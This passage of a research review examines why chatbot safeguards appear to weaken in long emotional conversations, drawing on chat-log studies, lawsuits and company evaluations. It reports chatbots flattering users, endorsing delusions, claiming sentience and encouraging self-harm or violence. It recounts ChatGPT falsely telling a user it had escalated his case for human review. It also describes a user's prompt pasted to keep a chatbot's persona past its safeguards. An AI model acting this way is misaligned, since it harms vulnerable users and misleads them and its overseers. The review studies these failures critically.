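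Laban and Hayashi's 39% drop in performance is often cited for this explanation, but it doesn't fit well. Their models went wrong when a request arrived in pieces and then failed to recover, which looks more like building on an early mistake than forgetting the beginning. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the original interpretation. It attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and reports that a method aimed at this gap considerably reduced the drop. If the ability comes back when the model understands the user better, context length can't have destroyed it.

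The emotional simulations are also evidence against simple dilution. Chia and colleagues' unsteered models remained stable for 20 turns, and in Aquilina and colleagues' matched conversations, users who were distressed but not delusional prompted few failures over 16 turns. However, those conversations are much shorter than a month of chatting. A product may not keep the whole month in context, since some providers automatically replace older messages with a summary. A researcher whom Straight Arrow interviewed worries about what such summaries keep, including how users like to be treated. A summary of the woman's first two weeks might include that she values gentle support but omit her sister.

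To test whether loss of early text explains the decline, researchers could pad a conversation with thousands of words of harmless small talk. They could also repeat the safety instructions just before each reply. If the padding didn't weaken the safeguards and the repetition didn't strengthen them, loss of early text would be a poor explanation.

### Nothing to refuse

The coverage claim is another explanation, because many emotional harms involve no request that a chatbot could refuse. Of the experiments here, Chia and colleagues' work on steered models most clearly separates refusing harmful requests from supporting people well. The table compares two models before and after steering, using the version the researchers selected for strong traits. An automated judge scored the traits from 0 to 100.

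| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen3-14B, before | Qwen3-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation without guidance | 14.6 | 60.7 | 17.0 | 59.5 |
| Romanticising loss and attachment | 4.3 | 64.3 | 8.3 | 71.5 |
| Unsafe replies to AdvBench requests | 5.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

After steering, Llama was a much worse companion, but it gave unsafe replies to only one of 520 harmful requests, down from 28. A developer who checked only refusals would have concluded that the steering had made it safer. Jailbreak scores were hardly more informative in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment.

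Like sycophancy, poor coverage is present from the start of the conversation. It can look like a decline because people often begin with the kinds of messages that developers test and only later reach situations that developers don't test, such as the indirect crises that chatbots missed in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

The woman's month could be condensed into one explicit test question: "I've seen almost nobody for four weeks and I've stopped counselling. Should I be worried?" A chatbot that answered this well but never raised the matter in the conversation would have the right judgement but no training in when to use it. If it told her not to worry, the problem wouldn't be a gap in recognising indirect cases, and an excessive readiness to agree would be a better explanation.

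### Which of these are shallowness

Critics mean three things by "shallow", one of which is poor coverage. Another is that training suppresses behaviour without removing it, and drift out of character resembles this. Lu and colleagues found a version of the Assistant Axis in base models, where it favoured helpful human roles such as therapists and consultants. They conclude that later training moves a model to the assistant's region but "only loosely tethers" it there, leaving the other characters available.

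A model's tendency to keep conceding after earlier concessions is related to shallowness in Qi and colleagues' strict sense, since in both cases the model has not learned to recover from a bad start. But recovering partway through a reply is a different skill from recovering in a later reply, and Qi and colleagues' recovery examples teach only the first.

Sycophancy is a different fault from shallow alignment. Developers successfully trained the behaviour they were aiming for, but their aim was slightly wrong, so extending the same training to every token of every reply would make the chatbot more consistently agreeable. Losing track of early messages is a separate fault, caused by a limit on how well models use long texts, and it would affect a coding assistant as much as a companion. Making refusals harder to undo would fix neither fault. For a user who asks for nothing forbidden, sycophancy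 probably matters most, and her chatbot could have it from the start.

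## Evidence from deployed chatbots and their users

Records of real chatbot use contain the words of people in trouble, which simulations can't provide. But they are much weaker evidence about causes than simulations are, because researchers usually don't control who talks to a chatbot or what it replies.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some participants volunteered through a survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Johnson and Huo's analysis of undesirable replies used the same 19 people. Because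 Moore and colleagues left out logs with no sign of delusions, researchers can use the sample to study how delusional conversations unfold but not to estimate how common they are.

One participant accounts for 31% of all the messages, and the two most active together account for 48%. The longest conversation ran to 5,067 messages, but the median was only 14, or about seven exchanges. Months of involvement with a chatbot therefore included many short conversations as well as a few very long ones. This limits how much a growing context can explain, since a new conversation starts without the old text unless the product or the user carries some of it over. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into one conversation after another.

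Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots say. They had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. The table gives some of the rates.

| Code | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
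| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

The last three belong to a group of six codes for sycophancy. At least one of the six applied to more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one passage of the paper, and to more than 80% according to another. Both figures are high, but the group is broad and includes restating what someone has said, which good listeners also do.

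The rates may also be too high because the Gemini model found more matches than human raters did. In a check of 280 randomly chosen pairs of message and code, a majority of the raters found a match in 25 pairs. The model found a match in 49, only 19 of which were among the raters' 25. Accuracy varied a lot between codes, so there is no simple correction, and Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

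They did check by hand every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%.

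These were explicit statements, the kind that safety training is supposed to cover. In Chandra and colleagues' tests with single statements of crisis, chatbots made for mental health support offered suitable resources at least 85% of the time. The gap may mean that chatbots respond worse later in a conversation, but the two studies used different chatbots and scoring. Moore and colleagues' percentages also combine early and late messages, so they can't show whether the same chatbot would have responded better at the start.

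### Who influences whom

A user who already holds a delusion might simply bring it to a chatbot that echoes it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the 19 people's logs to test this against the alternative, that each side strengthens the other's delusional statements. For a chatbot message, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_C + \beta_{HC}\,z_{HC} + \beta_{CC}\,z_{CC}$$

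where $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion and $\alpha_C$ sets the baseline. Each delusional message from the user adds to $z_{HC}$, and each one from the chatbot adds to $z_{CC}$. These quantities then decay by a factor of $e^{-\lambda}$ per turn, with a separate $\lambda$ for each. A matching equation covers the user's messages.

The table shows Mehta and colleagues' average estimates of how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds of another. Adding 1.25 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.5.

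| Influence | At full strength | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The user strongly affects the chatbot's replies, but this effect almost disappears within three turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies starts much smaller but lasts longer, and the effects of successive replies add up. By these estimates, a long run of delusional replies would by itself raise the probability of another from about 7% to over 80%. Averaged over the real conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences.

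Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made the fit significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbot simply echoes the user. But Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this only shows the chatbot's earlier messages help predict the user's later ones. As with Johnson and Huo's finding, this could be because the user stayed on one subject for a while.

The labelling could also produce some of the pattern. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous reply delusional when it followed obviously delusional messages. This would make messages appear to influence the ones shortly after them, which is where the estimates are largest.

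The results still fit the idea that chatbots build on their own concessions better than the idea that safeguards gradually weaken as conversations get longer. An influence that halves every two or three replies must be constantly renewed to last, and a few sober replies in a row would mostly end it. Johnson and Huo reached a similar conclusion about earlier undesirable content, but their data came from the same 19 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

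### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. His conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks gave up these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. This was an informal test of the previous explanations, because Gemini, unlike ChatGPT, had not spent weeks agreeing with him. But Gemini is also a different model, so the fresh start may not have made the difference.

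Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been misleading him and asked it to report the conversation. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter to OpenAI, and later that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

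Adler also ran some of the messages through classifiers that OpenAI had publicly released. Futurism reports that they labelled over 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and over 90% as affirming Brooks's uniqueness. These figures come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

Adler applied the classifiers afterwards, so his results don't show that OpenAI's live systems flagged the conversation at the time. He told Nolan that OpenAI had the means to detect the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to distress.

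If the classifiers are right, checking individual replies could have caught much of what went wrong, even though the harm developed over weeks. But the 85% figure means little without the rate in ordinary conversations. A chatbot helping someone plan a birthday party might also agree with nearly everything. To use such a classifier as an alarm, OpenAI would need to know how often it flags replies in harmless conversations, which can't be determined from one transcript.

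### Testers posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, an assessment made with Stanford's Brainstorm lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in both short and long exchanges. When testers explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm in a single message, the chatbots generally gave crisis resources and encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult. In longer conversations, where the signs emerged gradually, the chatbots missed them, drifted onto side issues or offered general advice. They also tended to look for physical causes, for instance attributing the symptoms of an eating disorder to a stomach problem.

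Common Sense Media describes the result as guardrails that degrade. However, the short tests used plain statements and the long ones used hints, so the chatbots may be poor at recognizing hints and might have missed them in a first message too. The assessment also doesn't report the number of conversations or the failure rates, so readers can't tell precisely how large the decline was or how the four products compare.

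Common Sense Media found that Claude was better than average at combining evidence from several messages, and harder to distract once it had recognised a pattern. The group suggests that chatbots treat each message somewhat independently. But the model normally has access to the whole conversation when it writes a reply, so the failure more likely lies in how the model uses that text. Claude's better performance suggests that training can improve this.

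### Following people over days and weeks

The evidence above does not measure how users' wellbeing changes. The largest attempt to do so is OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* (2025), which combined two studies. In one, OpenAI used automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional use was rare and concentrated in a small group of people. In the other, a randomised trial, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks.

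The researchers assigned people in the trial to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to help with brief use, but not with prolonged daily use. Personal conversations were associated with somewhat more loneliness but less emotional dependence. Most clearly, people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this finding is only a correlation. And since everybody used ChatGPT, we can't tell from the trial whether four weeks without it would have left them better off.

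Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, studied chatbots that play a character, such as a mentor or a romantic partner. They began by interviewing 16 users. One said the benefits appeared after a few months, when a character had helped them organise their thoughts and calm their nerves. Another felt comforted during the chats but noticed afterwards that they would rather talk to the character than to people, "and that realization feels bad".

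Deng and colleagues then followed 102 people for two weeks. Participants chatted daily during the first week on a platform the researchers had built on GPT-4.1 to resemble Character.AI, and did not use it during the second. All of them had used such chatbots before, and the study excluded people with serious mental health conditions. The researchers sorted participants by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

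| Group | People | Change in depression, week of use | Change in depression, week after | Exchanges flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | None clear | None clear | 24% |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | None clear | None clear | 6% |
| Mildly distressed | 10 | Fell | Rose, reported as significant | 11% |
| High on all three | 23 | Fell | No significant rise reported | 9% |

Mood also tended to improve within each day's session. Deng and colleagues conclude that the chatbots brought short-term relief that masked a later deterioration. The evidence for the deterioration comes from one group of ten people. The paper reports a test statistic of $Z = 1.05$ with $p = 0.040$, but a $Z$ of 1.05 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.29. The reported effect size fits the $Z$, so the $p$ is probably the mistake, and the deterioration could easily be due to chance.

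The relief is also uncertain because there was no comparison group, and people who score high on a depression questionnaire often score lower a week later whatever they do. The questionnaire asks about the previous two weeks, so the last round covered both the week of use and the week after.

A standard moderation tool screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked the ones it flagged, most of which involved violence or harassment. The healthy group had by far the highest rate of flagged exchanges. A likely explanation is that its members were enjoying darker stories. A provider that used these flags to find vulnerable users would have focused on the healthy group instead.

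Other studies report benefits. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot designed for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This comparison can't show whether the chatbot helped more than other regular attention would have, and a chatbot built and supervised for therapy differs from a general one. A LessWrong discussion, *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, cites a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said without prompting that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected those data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and, as with most reports of harm, nobody can check what would have happened without the chatbot.

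### What OpenAI acknowledged, and what two families allege

The most quoted evidence that safeguards weaken over long conversations comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". OpenAI's example was that ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned intent, but might give an answer that went against its safeguards after many messages over a long time.

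OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the drift it describes existed, because the company had good reason not to exaggerate the problem and can see far more conversations than anyone outside. It is poor evidence of how large the problem was or what caused it, because OpenAI gave no failure rates and didn't explain how it found the problem.

The same post describes two other failures that don't depend on the length of the conversation. Classifiers sometimes let through content they should have blocked because they rated it as less serious than it was. Also, if someone said after two sleepless nights that they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with them. This second failure is a gap in what the safeguards cover, and it could happen in the first reply.

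In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California's Superior Court. According to NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?*, they claim that ChatGPT validated their son's thoughts of self-harm and that this led to his suicide. They allege that when he said life was meaningless, ChatGPT answered with affirming messages that kept him engaged. In the earlier Garcia case, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Deng and colleagues write that he reportedly died after emotionally charged conversations with a character on the service. Moore and colleagues report that seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

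These are allegations, and a complaint presents the evidence that favours the person suing. Lawyers choose which messages to quote from possibly thousands, so a reader can't tell how the chatbot usually responded. Cases like these may still become an important source, because a court can order a company to hand over complete logs and internal records that researchers never see.

If the allegations in the Raine case are accurate, they describe more than one fault. Affirming someone's despair to keep the conversation going sounds like sycophancy, while giving an answer the chatbot would have refused at the start would be drift. The court or a researcher would need the early conversations as well as the last ones to tell the two apart.

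### Missing denominators and missing people

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 reports of harm from users and from other people who knew of the harm. Its raters found delusions in 102 of them. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. The psychiatric cases are valuable because they don't depend on people volunteering for a study of chatbot harm. However, neither count measures how common such harm is among chatbot users.

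ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. If, for illustration, 20 in every 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, about 160,000 ChatGPT users would have one each year, or some 3,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of those people would have talked to it about their delusions. To show that chatbots add to this number, researchers would have to compare similar people who use them more and less.

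OpenAI is in the best position to know what share of its users show signs of distress, and it has published estimates. Georgetown Law (2025) objects that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail and that the company warned later figures might not be comparable. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that AI companies in general are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

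Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. About 400 posts dealt with dependency, relapse or ways of cutting down, and 56 with harmful outputs or damage to mental health. People who join a forum on addiction will naturally write about addiction, but many of these users were worried about how much they talked to a chatbot, and a test for unsafe replies would not detect that.

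The woman who withdrew from her friends over a month would be missing from nearly all this evidence. She didn't think she had been harmed, so she wouldn't have answered the survey, joined the forum or gone to court. If she had donated her chat logs, Moore and colleagues would have excluded them because she had no delusions. In a trial like OpenAI and MIT's, her withdrawal might have appeared as a small fall in one participant's socialising score. Studies that start from reported harm over-represent dramatic cases, in which at least some of the replies are usually recognisably bad even when read alone.

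Even with a complete set of logs, researchers could misjudge the effect of conversation length, because distressed people may talk for longer. Moore and colleagues found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. They suggest that such messages may encourage excessive use. But someone who is lonely and already attached to a chatbot would probably express more affection and stay longer, and a romantic role-play takes more messages than a request for a recipe.

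This can also make a chatbot appear to get worse during long conversations when it doesn't. Suppose one user in ten is distressed, and the chatbot fails on 5% of its replies to distressed users and 1% of its replies to calm ones, at every point in the conversation. The failure rate for first replies is then 1.4%. If all the distressed users but only one in 20 of the calm users are still talking at the hundredth reply, distressed users make up 69% of those who remain. The failure rate is now about 3.8%, nearly three times as high, although it hasn't changed for either group.

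Researchers can avoid this error by comparing early and late replies within the same conversations, using only those that lasted to the end. They would still have to account for users whose condition got worse along the way. To do that, they could run the test described earlier with real messages, sending the same message after different histories. This would put no user at risk.

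## Tests of safeguards added around the model

An external safeguard's ability to detect problems depends on how much text it reads. A message filter checks one message, or one message and its reply, while a conversation-level safeguard reads the whole conversation so far. Some newer safeguards also carry information from one conversation to the next. This matters when individual conversations are short, as in Moore and colleagues' chat logs, where half had no more than about seven exchanges.

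Suppose, as an invented example, that one user in 1,000 is approaching a crisis, and that such users are three times as likely as others to write remarks like "I'm so tired of all this". After one such remark, the chance that the user is approaching a crisis is still only about 0.3%. Six remarks multiply the odds by $3^6 = 729$, which raises the chance to about 42%. A filter that checks each message separately stays at about 0.3%, because it starts again from one in 1,000 every time. The 42% figure assumes that the remarks are independent evidence, but one bad evening could produce all six. Harmless remarks also add up over a long record, so a safeguard that reads more text can raise more false alarms.

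The simplest conversation-level safeguard would count how often a conversation triggers a message filter, as Adler in effect did with the Brooks transcript. Another safeguard is to switch models partway through a conversation, which OpenAI began doing for sensitive conversations in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens "on a per-message basis" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Even if the system reads the whole conversation before each decision, the extra care could end with the next message that looks ordinary.

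### Two filters on emotional conversations

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation tools on 258 transcripts of counselling between people, 104 of which earlier researchers had rated as low quality. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, even though clients in therapy talk about self-harm and abuse. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about nine in ten of those flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers much of a counsellor's job. Salmani and Lewis used a later version of Llama Guard to judge their medical conversations, which is another reason to be careful with those results.

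Kim and colleagues also checked whether the tools caught harmful replies by counsellors. They report recall, which is the share of harmful replies a tool caught, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless replies the tool did not flag. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from those two figures.

| Tool | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
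|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 32.5% |
| Mistral model fine-tuned on counselling data | 51.4% | 35.0% |

Llama Guard flagged harmful replies hardly more often than harmless ones. The specially trained model did better, but still missed nearly half of the harmful replies. The sample may have been small, since the last three recall figures exactly match 1, 12 and 18 out of 35. OpenAI's tool checks for harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not for bad counselling, so a counsellor can give terrible advice politely without being flagged.

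GAUGE, which Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) present in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, looks for emotional escalation without toxic language. While a chatbot writes a reply, GAUGE records the probabilities that the model gives to a list of emotional words at each token, whether or not those words appear. It averages their logarithms over the reply to get a vector $z$, then compares this with a direction $\lambda$ learned from dialogues labelled safe or harmful:

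$$\text{risk} = \frac{\lambda \cdot z}{\|\lambda\|\,\|z\|}$$

A reply could score as risky without containing the word "hopeless" if "hopeless" was often a likely next word. The method adds only 2–3% to the running time.

The trajectory Park and colleagues describe runs over the tokens of one reply. Earlier messages affect the score only through the model's predictions, and GAUGE keeps no record of previous scores. In tests with one Llama model, GAUGE ranked a harmful dialogue above a safe one about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard and 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier that ranked the dialogues no better than chance.

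On another test, of 299 requests unsuitable for children, GAUGE missed 6% and Llama Guard missed 97%. But Park and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test, and a safeguard that flagged everything would have missed none. A safeguard for emotional support also has to distinguish replies that help the user from replies that deepen their despair, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE might flag "I understand why you feel hopeless" in either case.

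### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update made with help from more than 170 clinicians, about two months after the company admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI retrained the model and also added external safeguards, including wider access to crisis lines, switching between models and reminders to take breaks. It estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent.

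OpenAI claims "over 95% reliability" in long conversations on a new set of difficult cases, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The accompanying chart covers conversations in which users ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, so the test addresses the failure OpenAI had admitted, in which ChatGPT refuses at first but gives in after many messages. The test doesn't measure whether ChatGPT notices that someone is slowly getting worse. OpenAI doesn't state how long the conversations were, how many it used, or whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. If it refers to replies, failures could still add up quickly over a long conversation.

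OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives starting rates for other tests. A language model graded the replies, and the table shows the share it did not mark as unsafe.

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

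OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which can exaggerate progress. If two models each fail on a random 10% of cases, and testers keep only the cases that the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI's older model didn't score zero, so this selection explains at most part of the gain. Psychiatrists and psychologists provided some independent support for the improvement. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

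The emotional-reliance training might have helped the woman who withdrew from her friends over a month. In OpenAI's example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT says it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace them, and asks why talking to it feels easier. The woman made a similar comment to her chatbot early in the month, but it didn't ask why. A reply like ChatGPT's would have come at a useful moment, though it might not have changed the rest of the month.

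OpenAI has continued these tests with newer models. It wrote in a November 2025 system card that its difficult cases are typically very long conversations that already contain undesirable replies by older models, so they test whether a model can recover from those replies as well as its judgement. OpenAI reports that a voice model released in 2026 scored 0.98 on hard synthetic prompts for self-harm and 0.91 on those for emotional reliance, while the previous voice model scored 0.72 on both. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request.

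### Notes that carry over between conversations

A warning sign and the request that makes it urgent may appear in different conversations. A man might write on Monday that his family would be better off without him, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask how to make a will quickly. By itself, the second message is an ordinary legal question.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context, so the improvements come from both the notes and retraining. The table shows the reported gains in safe responses.

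| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI ran these tests internally on deliberately difficult cases, and its announcement gives no starting rates. If the 50% gain means that the share of safe responses grew by half, the share could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It can't have started above 67%, so ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of these cases before the change. If the gain means that failures fell by half, the share of safe responses could have risen from 98% to 99%. The first reading fits the wording better, but the second is possible.

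In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in a later, unrelated conversation. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

OpenAI limits the notes to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so nothing in the withdrawn woman's first three weeks would have warranted a note.

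### Anthropic's tests of recovery

In a post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reports how often its models responded appropriately in three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.1 is the oldest of the three models in the table.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
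| Continuing an older model's troubled conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The single-message scores are nearly identical, so a developer who used only those tests would have seen almost no difference between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The other scores differ widely. The longer tests also had stricter criteria, such as asking clarifying questions and offering resources without being overbearing, so the drop from the first row to the second doesn't prove that the models got worse during a conversation.

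For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared and asked the newer models to continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, so a model can usually respond well even after bad replies, at least when the danger is fairly clear. Training can evidently do a lot to keep earlier concessions from leading to more.

Opus 4.5 did far worse on a similar test of sycophancy, correcting course in only 10% of older conversations, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that needed correcting, so even an ideal model might score well below 100%, but this doesn't explain the gap between Haiku and Opus. Anthropic says the gap arose because it trained Haiku to push back more, which users can find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus. Someone in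 an explicit crisis would benefit from Opus 4.5's skill at recovery, but the withdrawn woman might have been better off with Haiku.

Anthropic ran the suicide and self-harm tests without the instructions that the model gets on Anthropic's chat service, so the results describe the model, not the whole product. The service also has a classifier that shows a banner with crisis resources, but Anthropic gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for it. Safeguards outside the model can make a large difference. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges some worse responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and says that new instructions on its chat service largely corrected them while it worked on retraining. Anthropic also reports that safety instructions helped with Mythos 5.1. A company that builds a companion app on the same model would have to write and test its own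 instructions.

### An independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced protections for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares the product before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows the replies to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

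| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in replies with any resource could easily be chance, but some changes were much larger. For depression prompts, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often a safety check, but only 13% did afterwards. When one tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, ChatGPT didn't ask where the friend was.

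Common Sense Media points out that the model may have changed between July and September, so the comparison shows what teenagers received without isolating the effect of the new protections. The reviewers also judged much of the advice clinically sound. ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie count for dieting, for example, and recognised fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of danger.

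The most disputed finding is about alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent received an alert. In the much longer before-and-after tests, testers received four alerts, including one that came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another that came three days after. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a message is.

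OpenAI objects that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media answers that it had linked some of its accounts for longer, but doesn't say how many. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI also suggests that a technical fault may have delayed messages, and its employees review all flagged content before notifying a parent. A slow review or a fault could explain some of the missing alerts, and four alerts are too few to establish what triggers them. If Common Sense Media is right, though, the system can miss a single explicit statement because it needs more evidence before alerting a parent. A message filter has the opposite weakness, since it can miss warning signs that build up over many messages. A safeguard needs to respond to both explicit statements and gradual signs.

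Safeguards that rely on a record of a user's disclosures also depend on whether the user can erase it. One tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but it still recommended talking to an adult. It isn't clear whether such a request would have erased a safety summary.

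Break reminders had a similar gap. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none during three hours in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. ChatGPT also treated attachment to itself differently from other risks. It reliably referred teenagers to a trusted adult when another person might harm them. But when a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, its reply treated the concern as serious and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

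### False alarms, privacy and refusals

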